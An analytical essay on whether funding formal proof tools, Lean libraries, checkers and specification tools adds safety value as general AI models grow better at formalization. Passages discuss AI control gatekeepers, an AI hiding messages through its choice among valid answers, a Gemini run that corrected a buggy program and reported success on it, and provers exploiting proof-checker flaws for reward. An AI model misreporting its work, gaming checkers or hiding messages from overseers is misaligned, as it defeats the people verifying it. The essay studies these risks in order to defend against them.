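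Far more money goes to general models. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's computing services over the next ten years, according to a GeekWire story reposted by PixelMind AI (2026). At an average of $10 billion a year, Anthropic alone would spend the table's total in eighteen days.

Most of that computing probably serves customers or trains models for other work. Suppose only a tenth of it, $1 billion a year, goes into research that improves reasoning, and r is 0.5. One year of that spending would yield as much formal progress as $500 million spent directly on formal research, more than everything in the table. When one budget is so much larger than the other, even a moderate r means that most formal progress is a by-product of the larger one.

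Money for the formal track pays for proof search, translation, libraries, checkers and tools for writing specifications. The conclusion above treats these as a single thing, but r is not the same for all of them.

### Proof search and translation

ARIA has already made a decision about proof search based on whether the work would happen without its funding. It had planned to give one non-profit organization £18 million to develop the machine learning for the whole programme, but cancelled the grant close to the application deadline of October 1, 2025. David Dalrymple, who ran the programme at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Four or five frontier models in a row had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities ARIA needed would "come online soon by default".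 ARIA moved the £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to tools.

This prediction came true the next year, when general models wrote the Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Navier–Stokes result without any grant for a dedicated prover.

Menlo Ventures argues for the opposite view on the grounds that language models produce plausible output with no guarantee of correctness, and that this comes from their design, so the next generation won't fix it. AxiomMath trains systems whose output Lean has verified. But anyone can connect a general model to Lean, and Lean's kernel then checks its proofs just as strictly. The guarantee comes from Lean, so the argument is a better reason to pay for Lean than for a specialized prover. AxiomMath may still be a good investment if its prover is cheaper or more reliable than a general model, but a donor needs a stronger reason than that.

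Laboratories also supply a good deal of translation. OpenAI needed no grant to produce the Lean versions of its October results. But it has an obvious interest in showing that its own results are correct, and much less in translating an obscure paper from the 1970s that an engineer needs.

A grant for translation can soon end up paying for work that would happen anyway. In December 2024 XTX gave Project Numina, a non-profit, €3 million to formalize and publicly release up to 100,000 mathematical problems and proofs. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers said then that the time it takes people to learn Lean was holding it back, and that good automatic formalization would remove most of that barrier. Less than two years later, anyone who can pay for a general model can have it do much of this work. The grant may well have made a difference in 2024, but the same grant would add far less now. Numina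 also hoped its work would benefit AI more broadly, and listed "general progress in AI reasoning" among its aims.

An expert's reading of the Lean statement is the part of translation that laboratories supply least reliably, but they have begun to pay for something close to it. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reports that the three organizations committed $15 million in October 2026 to help mathematicians cope with AI. Each company contributed $5 million, with Anthropic's share including cash, computing and access to Claude. The money will support workshops and conferences where researchers evaluate AI-assisted results. It could pay some specialists to check statements, but that isn't its stated purpose.

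### Libraries

Laboratories and start-ups now write millions of lines of Lean, and some of it is useful to others. Ashwin Swaminathan of AxiomMath said that people who want to verify new work in algebraic geometry can build on the company's version of the Stacks Project, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*. The company's founder, Karina Hong, gave a commercial reason for the work, saying that AI agents need a reliable library and that poor early engineering decisions would spread to everything the agents build on it.

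A shared library also needs people to settle on common definitions, review contributions and keep old material working. Volunteers have done most of this work for Mathlib, but they can't keep up. Gerko's $5 million pays for professional reviewers and software that makes reviewing faster. The AI for Math Fund pays for links between Mathlib and other resources. MIT News reports that David Roe and Andrew Sutherland of MIT are using one of the fund's grants to connect Mathlib to a large database of L-functions and modular forms.

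A laboratory that paid for Mathlib's reviewers would help its competitors as much as itself, which is the usual reason companies spend too little on things everybody can use. Under its rules, the fund therefore supports projects that are "less likely to happen in a business-as-usual scenario" and that no single laboratory has an incentive to take on.

Those are conditions for applicants, and they don't show that the funded projects needed the grants to go ahead. The fund supported 29 of the 280 submissions in its first round. It could check whether the other 251 teams did their work anyway, but no such follow-up seems to exist. If most of them did, the grants added little.

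AI may also take over some of the reviewing. In Tau Ceti, a project of the Lean FRO, mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the Lean code, and AI reviewers judge each contribution against published criteria before it can enter the library. If that works, donors will no longer need to fund much of the routine reviewing, and mathematicians will mainly have to decide what the library should contain.

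### Checkers

A laboratory could easily write its own proof checker, but it would be of little use to anyone who doubts the laboratory. A second checker is valuable because it is independent of whoever produced the proof.

The Lean FRO supplies much of this independent checking. According to Lean's website, it made con-leche, one of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof. By February 2027 it plans to release a command that rechecks a project with every kernel that comes with Lean, and to include comparator in the standard distribution. Laboratories also contribute through AI research teams with access to next-generation models, which are helping the organization harden the kernel, but the kernel is a public tool that the laboratories don't maintain.

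De Moura told the Simons Foundation that "without this money, it would be impossible to run" Lean as the product its users now expect. He benefits from the donations, but the companies' behaviour somewhat supports his claim. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* describes Lean as the backbone of the company's mission, yet the gift was only 0.25% of the $120 million the company had just raised.

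Amazon's gift, by contrast, is evidence that a large company can have a commercial reason to fund an independent checker. Amazon uses Lean to check the language in which customers limit what their AI agents may do. Cook and Bice say that customers, auditors and regulators find it easier to trust a proof when they can inspect the tools themselves, which is why Amazon prefers to pay an outside organization. A gift of this size took three years to arrive, and other donors kept the work going until then. Now that it has arrived, the next donor's million probably adds less than Gerko's did. That could change around 2028, when the Lean FRO reaches the end of its planned five years and has to become a permanent foundation.

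### Tools for writing specifications

Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis she revised in May 2026, expects that once machines can find proofs at scale, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. ARIA's new plan therefore spends more on tools that help people put vague goals into words and show them edge cases, counterexamples and assumptions they hadn't noticed.

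ARIA also funds theory, because current formal languages can't easily describe many of the systems relevant to its work. A power grid run by a neural network, for example, combines software with physical equipment and random demand. A specification for the grid might limit how much the likelihood of harm can increase compared with doing nothing. The people who live with the risk may disagree about where to set that limit, so ARIA supports research on how to combine such preferences fairly.

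General laboratories will supply part of this work without a grant. Their customers want coding agents that understand what a user means, and an agent that asks good questions about a vague request is helping to write a specification. But no laboratory has much reason to work out how the public should decide what risk is acceptable for a power grid, or how a regulator can tell whether a proof is about the system actually in use. Of the five kinds of formal spending, this is the one most likely to fund work that would not otherwise happen. It is also the hardest to judge from results, because the programme runs until the end of 2027 and its tools are still in development.

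High additionality doesn't guarantee low spillover. ARIA will release its tools as open source, and Dalrymple hopes AI companies will train on them. He thinks tasks such as verifying a firewall would teach models to write code together with a proof that it is correct. The kernel's check would also be harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. He calls this a "win-win", since better models would make the tools more useful.

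In the model's terms, ARIA is deliberately paying to raise the laboratories' formal ability. Whether the funding also raises their informal ability depends on s. Once the tools are public, ARIA can't limit that effect by choosing who trains on them.

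## Whether the safety advantage needs translation to stay hard

Step 4 of the argument is that any differential advantage of formal provers lasts only while translation is hard. Advocates have claimed three such advantages, and easy translation affects each of them differently:

- Narrowness: a prover that knows only Lean has few dangerous skills.
- Checkable output: people can use a prover's results without trusting the prover.
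- Defence: cheap proofs make software harder to attack.

Alex Ray's early case for provers rested on defence, though he expected to lose much of his optimism if provers stopped being narrow.

### A prover that knows only Lean

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, explained why narrowness might matter in a debate that *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes at length. He thought a machine might learn a vast number of shallow proof patterns through self-play and combine them with deep search. It could then prove theorems somewhat beyond human reach without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Human mathematicians, in his view, reuse abilities that people also apply to making tools and dealing with one another, so a machine that did mathematics the human way would be more likely to become good at manipulating people. This partly answers the forum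 user who, in *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?*, saw no way to bound what a mathematical AI could do, because the bound depends on how the machine does its mathematics.

Yudkowsky said he would pursue a theorem-proving AI if a single machine-readable proof could save the world, but nobody has found a theorem like that. The post that quotes him suggests using a mathematical AI to earn money for an organization that polices dangerous AI research. It adds that the AI might break common encryption or find unknown security flaws if somebody stated those tasks formally, so even a very narrow prover could help an attacker.

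Narrowness also makes a prover less useful. Alignment researchers have long discussed a sealed AI that may output only proofs of theorems people chose in advance, with a checker that reports whether each proof is valid. Such a system could hardly manipulate anyone. But its users would have to know which theorem to ask for, and in alignment research, thinking of the theorem is usually most of the work. An AI that could suggest theorems would be more useful, but it could also steer its users.

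A system that includes a reliable translator can't be narrow, because translation requires broad knowledge of language and the subject. Developers could use a general model to write statements and a separate, Lean-only prover to search for proofs. The prover would stay narrow, but its users would still depend on the general model. Few developers would have a reason to build such a prover, now that general models prove hard theorems in Lean by themselves.

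Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains widely used software for testing Python programs, doubts that using AI only as a tool would offer lasting protection. In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he predicts that somebody will ask the tool which action is best and have it express the answer as robot commands. Repeating this in a simple loop turns the tool into an agent. Easy translation strengthens his point. A prover that accepts only Lean can't answer such a question until somebody formalizes the robot and its surroundings, and a good translator would do much of that work.

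Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has argued for years that AI safety needs formal proof, replied to the talk in the comments on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He thinks any problem people want solved could go to an AI that accepts only formal specifications and returns solutions with proofs. He grants that someone might easily turn a powerful tool into an agent, and proposes infrastructure that such an agent couldn't subvert. His argument relies on checkable output and secure infrastructure, since a prover's narrowness doesn't protect anyone from other people's agents.

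### Results that need no trust

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that people can check a proof precisely, whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it. Omohundro proposes to put a gatekeeper between an AI and the world. The AI may compute in any way, but it must submit its solution with a proof that the solution meets a specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little computation, and blocks the solution if the check fails. For physical systems, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds a world model, a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI's output took effect.

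None of this requires translation to be hard. Easy translation would let many more people question the system, not just those who write Lean, and the system could give checkable answers to questions that nobody would have formalized by hand. Easier translation therefore increases this advantage, contrary to step 4, provided that somebody still audits the statements.

Hatfield-Dodds raises several objections to the scheme, including that even a small language model has far too many numerical weights for verification tools to handle. He also argues that a tool that treats the model's rounded arithmetic as exact will reach irrelevant conclusions. Ammann largely agrees but replies that the scheme proves claims about an AI's outputs within the world model, not about the AI's weights.

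He then objects that the world model only moves the problem, because somebody must now show that the model matches the world. He would rather safety researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model in which a temperature stays below 50 is true whether the temperature is 20 or 49, and an engineer can build on it. She would also monitor the running system and switch to a cautious backup when observations depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds answered that useful models of this kind are not feasible for important safety properties, and that monitoring would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. His objection to monitoring is too strict, because the guarantee is only that the system is safe if the model is true, and monitoring tests whether the model is true. But he is right that many people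 will take the word "guarantee" to be about the world.

The two sides also disagree about a proposal for DNA synthesis machines. Hatfield-Dodds understood it to require a proof that each sequence is harmless to humans, which he thought would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the machine would only have to check each sequence against a list that a biosafety board had approved. A translator could easily formalize "this sequence is on the list" today, but the board would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and a translator would not make that decision easier.

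An AI could also hide a message in its choice among valid answers. If 1,024 (2^10) answers meet the specification, choosing one can convey ten bits. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof, that the answer is the only valid one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This could work for a question with a single numerical answer, but it would rarely work for software, because many different programs can do the same job correctly. For software, she would settle for limiting how much information the choice can carry.

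Omohundro sometimes overstates what proof can do. He has written that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of every safety property a system has. The theorem covers only statements that hold in every structure satisfying the axioms. Suppose a program searches through all proofs from the usual axioms of mathematics and sounds an alarm if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the alarm never sounds, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, those same axioms can't prove that it never will. Omohundro's practical advice avoids this problem. He recommends that engineers give a hard search a time limit and a safe fallback, and then prove that the program respects the limit.

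### Sloppy formal code

Max von Hippel and Quinn Dougherty, who both work on verified software, warn that formal code can be as sloppy as any other code. For example, an engineer may prove that the Lean version of a Python program behaves like the original, but only by assuming that the program eventually stops. The theorem then doesn't help someone who worries that the program will hang.

An AI may also verify something other than the program it was given. Von Hippel and Dougherty asked an early version of Gemini to test a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake. Gemini corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported success. Engineers usually guard against this by running the original program and its formal version on the same inputs and comparing the results. A commenter suggested writing software in Lean from the start, so that only the compiler could introduce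 a difference. The reply was that most people who program with AI will probably keep using Python and TypeScript.

Von Hippel and Dougherty also warn that proof assistants have convenience features that someone can misuse to make a false theorem look proved, and that some have had flaws in their logic. When they wrote, the public bug list for the proof assistant Agda had 9 open and 74 closed reports of ways to prove a falsehood. An AI rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to exploit such flaws. One commenter thought Lean's weaknesses reflected its developers' priorities and were not hard to fix in principle, and later pointed to comparator, the Lean tool built for untrusted proofs. Engineers have to keep reducing this risk whether translation is hard or easy.

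Von Hippel and Dougherty still work on having AI write verified software. They place most of their hope in better ways to get specifications from people and to test those specifications.

### A rule for a file server

A small company has one rule about the documents on its server: "Staff may read their own team's files, except confidential ones."

Taken literally, the rule lets nobody read a confidential file, including the person who wrote it. A translator can notice this and offer two versions with a case that separates them. Suppose Ana owns a confidential salary review. May she open it? The company has to answer, because the sentence doesn't. Suppose it decides that people may always read files they own. In Lean, the rule, a program that applies it and the proof could look like this:

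```lean
structure User where
  uid : Nat
  team : Nat

structure File where
  owner : Nat
  team : Nat
  confidential : Bool

-- The specification
def Allowed (u : User) (f : File) : Prop :=
  u.uid = f.owner ∨ (u.team = f.team ∧ f.confidential = false)

-- The program
def mayRead (u : User) (f : File) : Bool :=
  if u.uid == f.owner then true
  else if f.confidential then false
  else u.team == f.team

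theorem mayRead_correct (u : User) (f : File) :
    mayRead u f = true ↔ Allowed u f := by
  by_cases h : u.uid = f.owner <;> cases hc : f.confidential <;>
    simp [mayRead, Allowed, h, hc]
```

The specification, `Allowed`, lets a user read a file if the user owns it, or if the file belongs to the user's team and isn't confidential. The theorem states that the program grants access exactly when the specification allows it. The proof splits into four cases, depending on whether the user owns the file and whether the file is confidential, and the tactic `simp` simplifies each one until nothing remains to prove. The theorem covers every user and file, while tests would cover only those that somebody thought to try.

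The double arrow matters because if the theorem required only that every reading the program permits is allowed, a program that refused every request would satisfy it. A company that cares only about leaks might accept that weaker theorem, but its staff would not, because they might be unable to read anything.

If the programmer had forgotten the line about confidential files, the proof would fail on the case where a colleague opens a teammate's confidential file. But a model that reads both the English rule and the faulty program might copy the mistake into the specification, and the proof would then succeed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines this danger. One remedy it studies is to have the model interpret the requirement as a separate task, before the code and the verifier can influence the specification.

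Translating the formal text back into English can catch mistakes in specifications, as it can in theorem statements. In *claimcheck*, Amster (2026) built a tool that does this and, to test such tools, assembled 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts in four languages, including Lean. For the file server, the English description would mention the exception for owners, and a manager who had never agreed to it would notice.

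Suppose Ana moves to another team. Under `Allowed`, she can still read everything she owns, including her old team's confidential files. A translator could find this case and ask about it, but the company has to decide whether it is acceptable.

| Stage | What a translator can do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| English rule | Offer different readings, with a case that separates them | Whether owners may read their own confidential files |
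| Specification | Write it in Lean and describe it in English | Whether Ana keeps her access when she changes team |
| Proof | Help a prover that starts from an informal argument | Nothing |
| Running server | Write tests that compare the server with the Lean program | Who marks files as confidential, and whether administrators and backups are exempt |

The theorem is about `mayRead`, but the real server probably runs different code. Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, has a formal model in Lean and a separate engine handwritten in Rust. Its developers run both on random inputs and compare the answers. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes an alternative in which a machine generates C code to enforce the rules and checks that code against them, but this method can express fewer kinds of rules. According to the paper, both approaches move trust elsewhere without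 eliminating it.

Researchers are already automating the step from English to Cedar. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a model turns an AI agent's written instructions into Cedar rules, and another model judges whether the rules match the intent of the instructions. *AutoCedar* (2026) examines whether rules that pass formal checks also match what the writer wanted. For 200 of its test cases, the designers chose the formal rule first and had a model write the English version from it. This lets them grade the answers, but it leaves out the hardest part of Ana's case, which is that the manager who wrote the sentence about confidential files had not thought about owners.

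### Saying what software should do

The case for defence begins with a few systems that already have proofs. Ammann points to seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers verified by hand. In a DARPA project called HACMS, expert attackers tried to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and the verified parts, including seL4, withstood the attacks. In her reply to the critics, she argues that AI tools for finding bugs help attackers as much as defenders, while verified software could free defenders from having to compete with attackers. Until now, proofs have been too expensive for most software.

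That burden is shrinking. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27 percent of the tasks in Lean, and on 44 percent in Verus and 82 percent in Dafny, which are both designed for verifying programs. When the Dafny program was already written and only the proof was missing, an easier task, the best success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. Those figures are from September 2025, and current models would probably do better. Real code was harder. GPT-5-mini, a small model, replicated 17 of 65 Lean proofs for a cryptography library, according to Lummis (2026) in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*. A single function in that library can take an expert days to verify.

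Bursuc and colleagues also found that adding an English description to the formal specification made no significant difference. Translation therefore seems to help software verification mainly by producing the specification, after which the English adds little for the prover to use.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects writing specifications to become the main work once proofs take little effort to produce. He thinks AI could help write them, and considers the loss of subtleties in translation a manageable risk. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) offers some support. In three scenarios that combined software with physical equipment, language models captured the main intent of written requirements and reliably set aside those that a formal model couldn't test. Three scenarios are too few to show how often translation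 would fail in practice.

Galois, a software verification company, is much less optimistic. Its *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that verification has succeeded with compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and operating-system cores because people agree on what these should do. For most software, there is no such agreement. Clients provide either two slides or thousands of pages of requirements, and when the verifiers find a contradiction, the clients say that it doesn't matter or that someone changed that part months ago. Galois spent several years formalizing the PDF file format, which has a well-maintained written standard. But PDF readers also try to open broken files, and each repairs them differently, so nobody could say whether most of the files in a large collection were good or bad. The finished specification matched neither what PDF readers do nor what anyone thought they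 should do.

Omohundro thinks that every programmer who writes decent code has an argument in mind for why the code is correct, so an AI should need only a little more work to make the argument formal. But Galois has found that designers often lack such an argument, because they have never considered most of the situations a complete specification would cover. When the verifiers ask about one of these situations, the client doesn't know the answer, so there is no intention for a translator to formalize.

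Defenders don't always need a complete specification, though. The Rust programming language has a built-in check that rules out memory errors in ordinary code, and Galois counts this as a useful specification even though it doesn't cover what the program is for. Nobody can fully specify a web browser, but people can specify that one web page must not read another's passwords. Translation helps defence wherever people can state what must never happen, which is possible for far more software than the few kinds with complete specifications.

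Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security but doesn't consider it an AI safety agenda in itself. Other commenters replied that security would keep spies from stealing powerful models and help laboratories contain AI systems they don't trust. He accepts that it can be part of a safety agenda. In his talk, he makes the stronger point that verified tools don't replace work on general AI systems. Dedicated software won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep building general systems, and somebody must deal with their risks.

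### A period to use

In May 2026 Kumar made a different case on LessWrong, based on timing. Kumar expected AI to be nearly superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, before it could automate AI research. For a while, people would then be able to verify and understand the behaviour of AI systems faster than those systems improved. Kumar cites forecasts from the AI Futures group of automated coders around June 2028 and superhuman AI researchers around December 2028. If this period began at the end of March 2027, it would last 15 to 21 months. The Lean proofs of autumn 2026 suggest it may have started early.

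Kumar thought that there were too few tools for writing specifications to make good use of the period, and that almost nobody was preparing to use more than $100 million of computing to produce mathematics that would help safety. Several commenters saw a different shortage. One said that there are basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much, because turning a question about AI into such a problem is already most of the work. Another said that alignment needs better concepts more than additional guarantees.

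Kumar replied that questions differ in how close they are to mathematics. Specifications for software seem within reach, and a precise account of the mind may be very far off. Between them are questions such as how to break a neural network down into understandable circuits. For these, if proofs took little effort to produce, researchers could propose a definition, see at once what follows from it, and discard it if it was bad.

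An earlier post, *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, helps to separate these shortages. In it, an undergraduate urged each alignment researcher to prepare between 100 and 1,000 questions for the strong Lean provers that seemed to be only months away. After a few weeks of learning Lean, the student found that nobody had formalized most of the objects the questions would mention, including Nash equilibria and the basic notions of computational complexity. Formalizing them soon became too much work for one person. But textbooks define all of these objects, so a reliable translator could now supply the missing definitions. It couldn't do this for concepts that nobody has put into words, and the commenters' objection applies to those. Easy translation makes the rest of Kumar's period more useful.

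Some people would address the shortage of concepts by training AI systems to reason better about them. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that the same weakness may be holding back AI research, so the training could speed up that research too. Provers have an advantage here, since a system can get better at filling in Lean proofs without getting better at choosing research directions. This advantage comes from the narrowness of proof search and applies only to it.

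In another exchange, a critic doubted that theory in general favours safety at all, since it has contributed little to deep learning so far, and a theory good enough to help safety might also improve training. The reply was that developers can make AI more capable by trying many things and keeping what works, while a safety measure has to work every time. This is a good reason to think that safety depends more on theory than capability does, but a particular result could still help both.

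### What a slowdown would preserve

If laboratories and funders agreed at the end of 2026 to stop improving autoformalization, this would do little to make mathematical AI narrow again. The leading general models already read papers, write software and prove theorems in Lean, and they learned most of this from ordinary text and code. The agreement would have to keep general models away from theorem proving altogether. A slowdown might have made more sense around 2021, when the best provers still resembled game-playing programs and developers could have kept them that way.

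If translation stayed hard, only people who write Lean, or who can pay someone who does, could ask for a checkable proof about their own problem. Everyone else would have to rely on an AI's informal reasoning and on the judgment of whoever reads it.

Keeping translation hard would mostly hurt defenders. An attacker can run a program and look for an input that makes it misbehave, without a specification. A defender has to specify what counts as misbehaviour and then prove that no input causes it. Attackers could also use a translator, for example to find places where a program departs from its documentation, but a defender who finds such a place first can repair it.

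Slowing the use of translations is easier to defend than slowing research on translation. Miranda's warning that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof applies to the file server. If the translator had misread the rule, the company's administrators might stop looking for leaks because they believed they had a proof that there were none. A hospital or power company could reasonably require that someone who knows the system review every translated specification before anyone relies on it. This would delay some projects, but tools such as Amster's, which come from research on translation, could shorten the delay.

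A funder might still worry that reliable translators will supply rewards for training general models. The published gains are small, but so were the models tested, so the worry is reasonable. It applies mainly to translating written proofs in bulk, which could produce millions of training rewards. A tool that asks a manager whether Ana should keep her access is more important for defence and produces far less training material.
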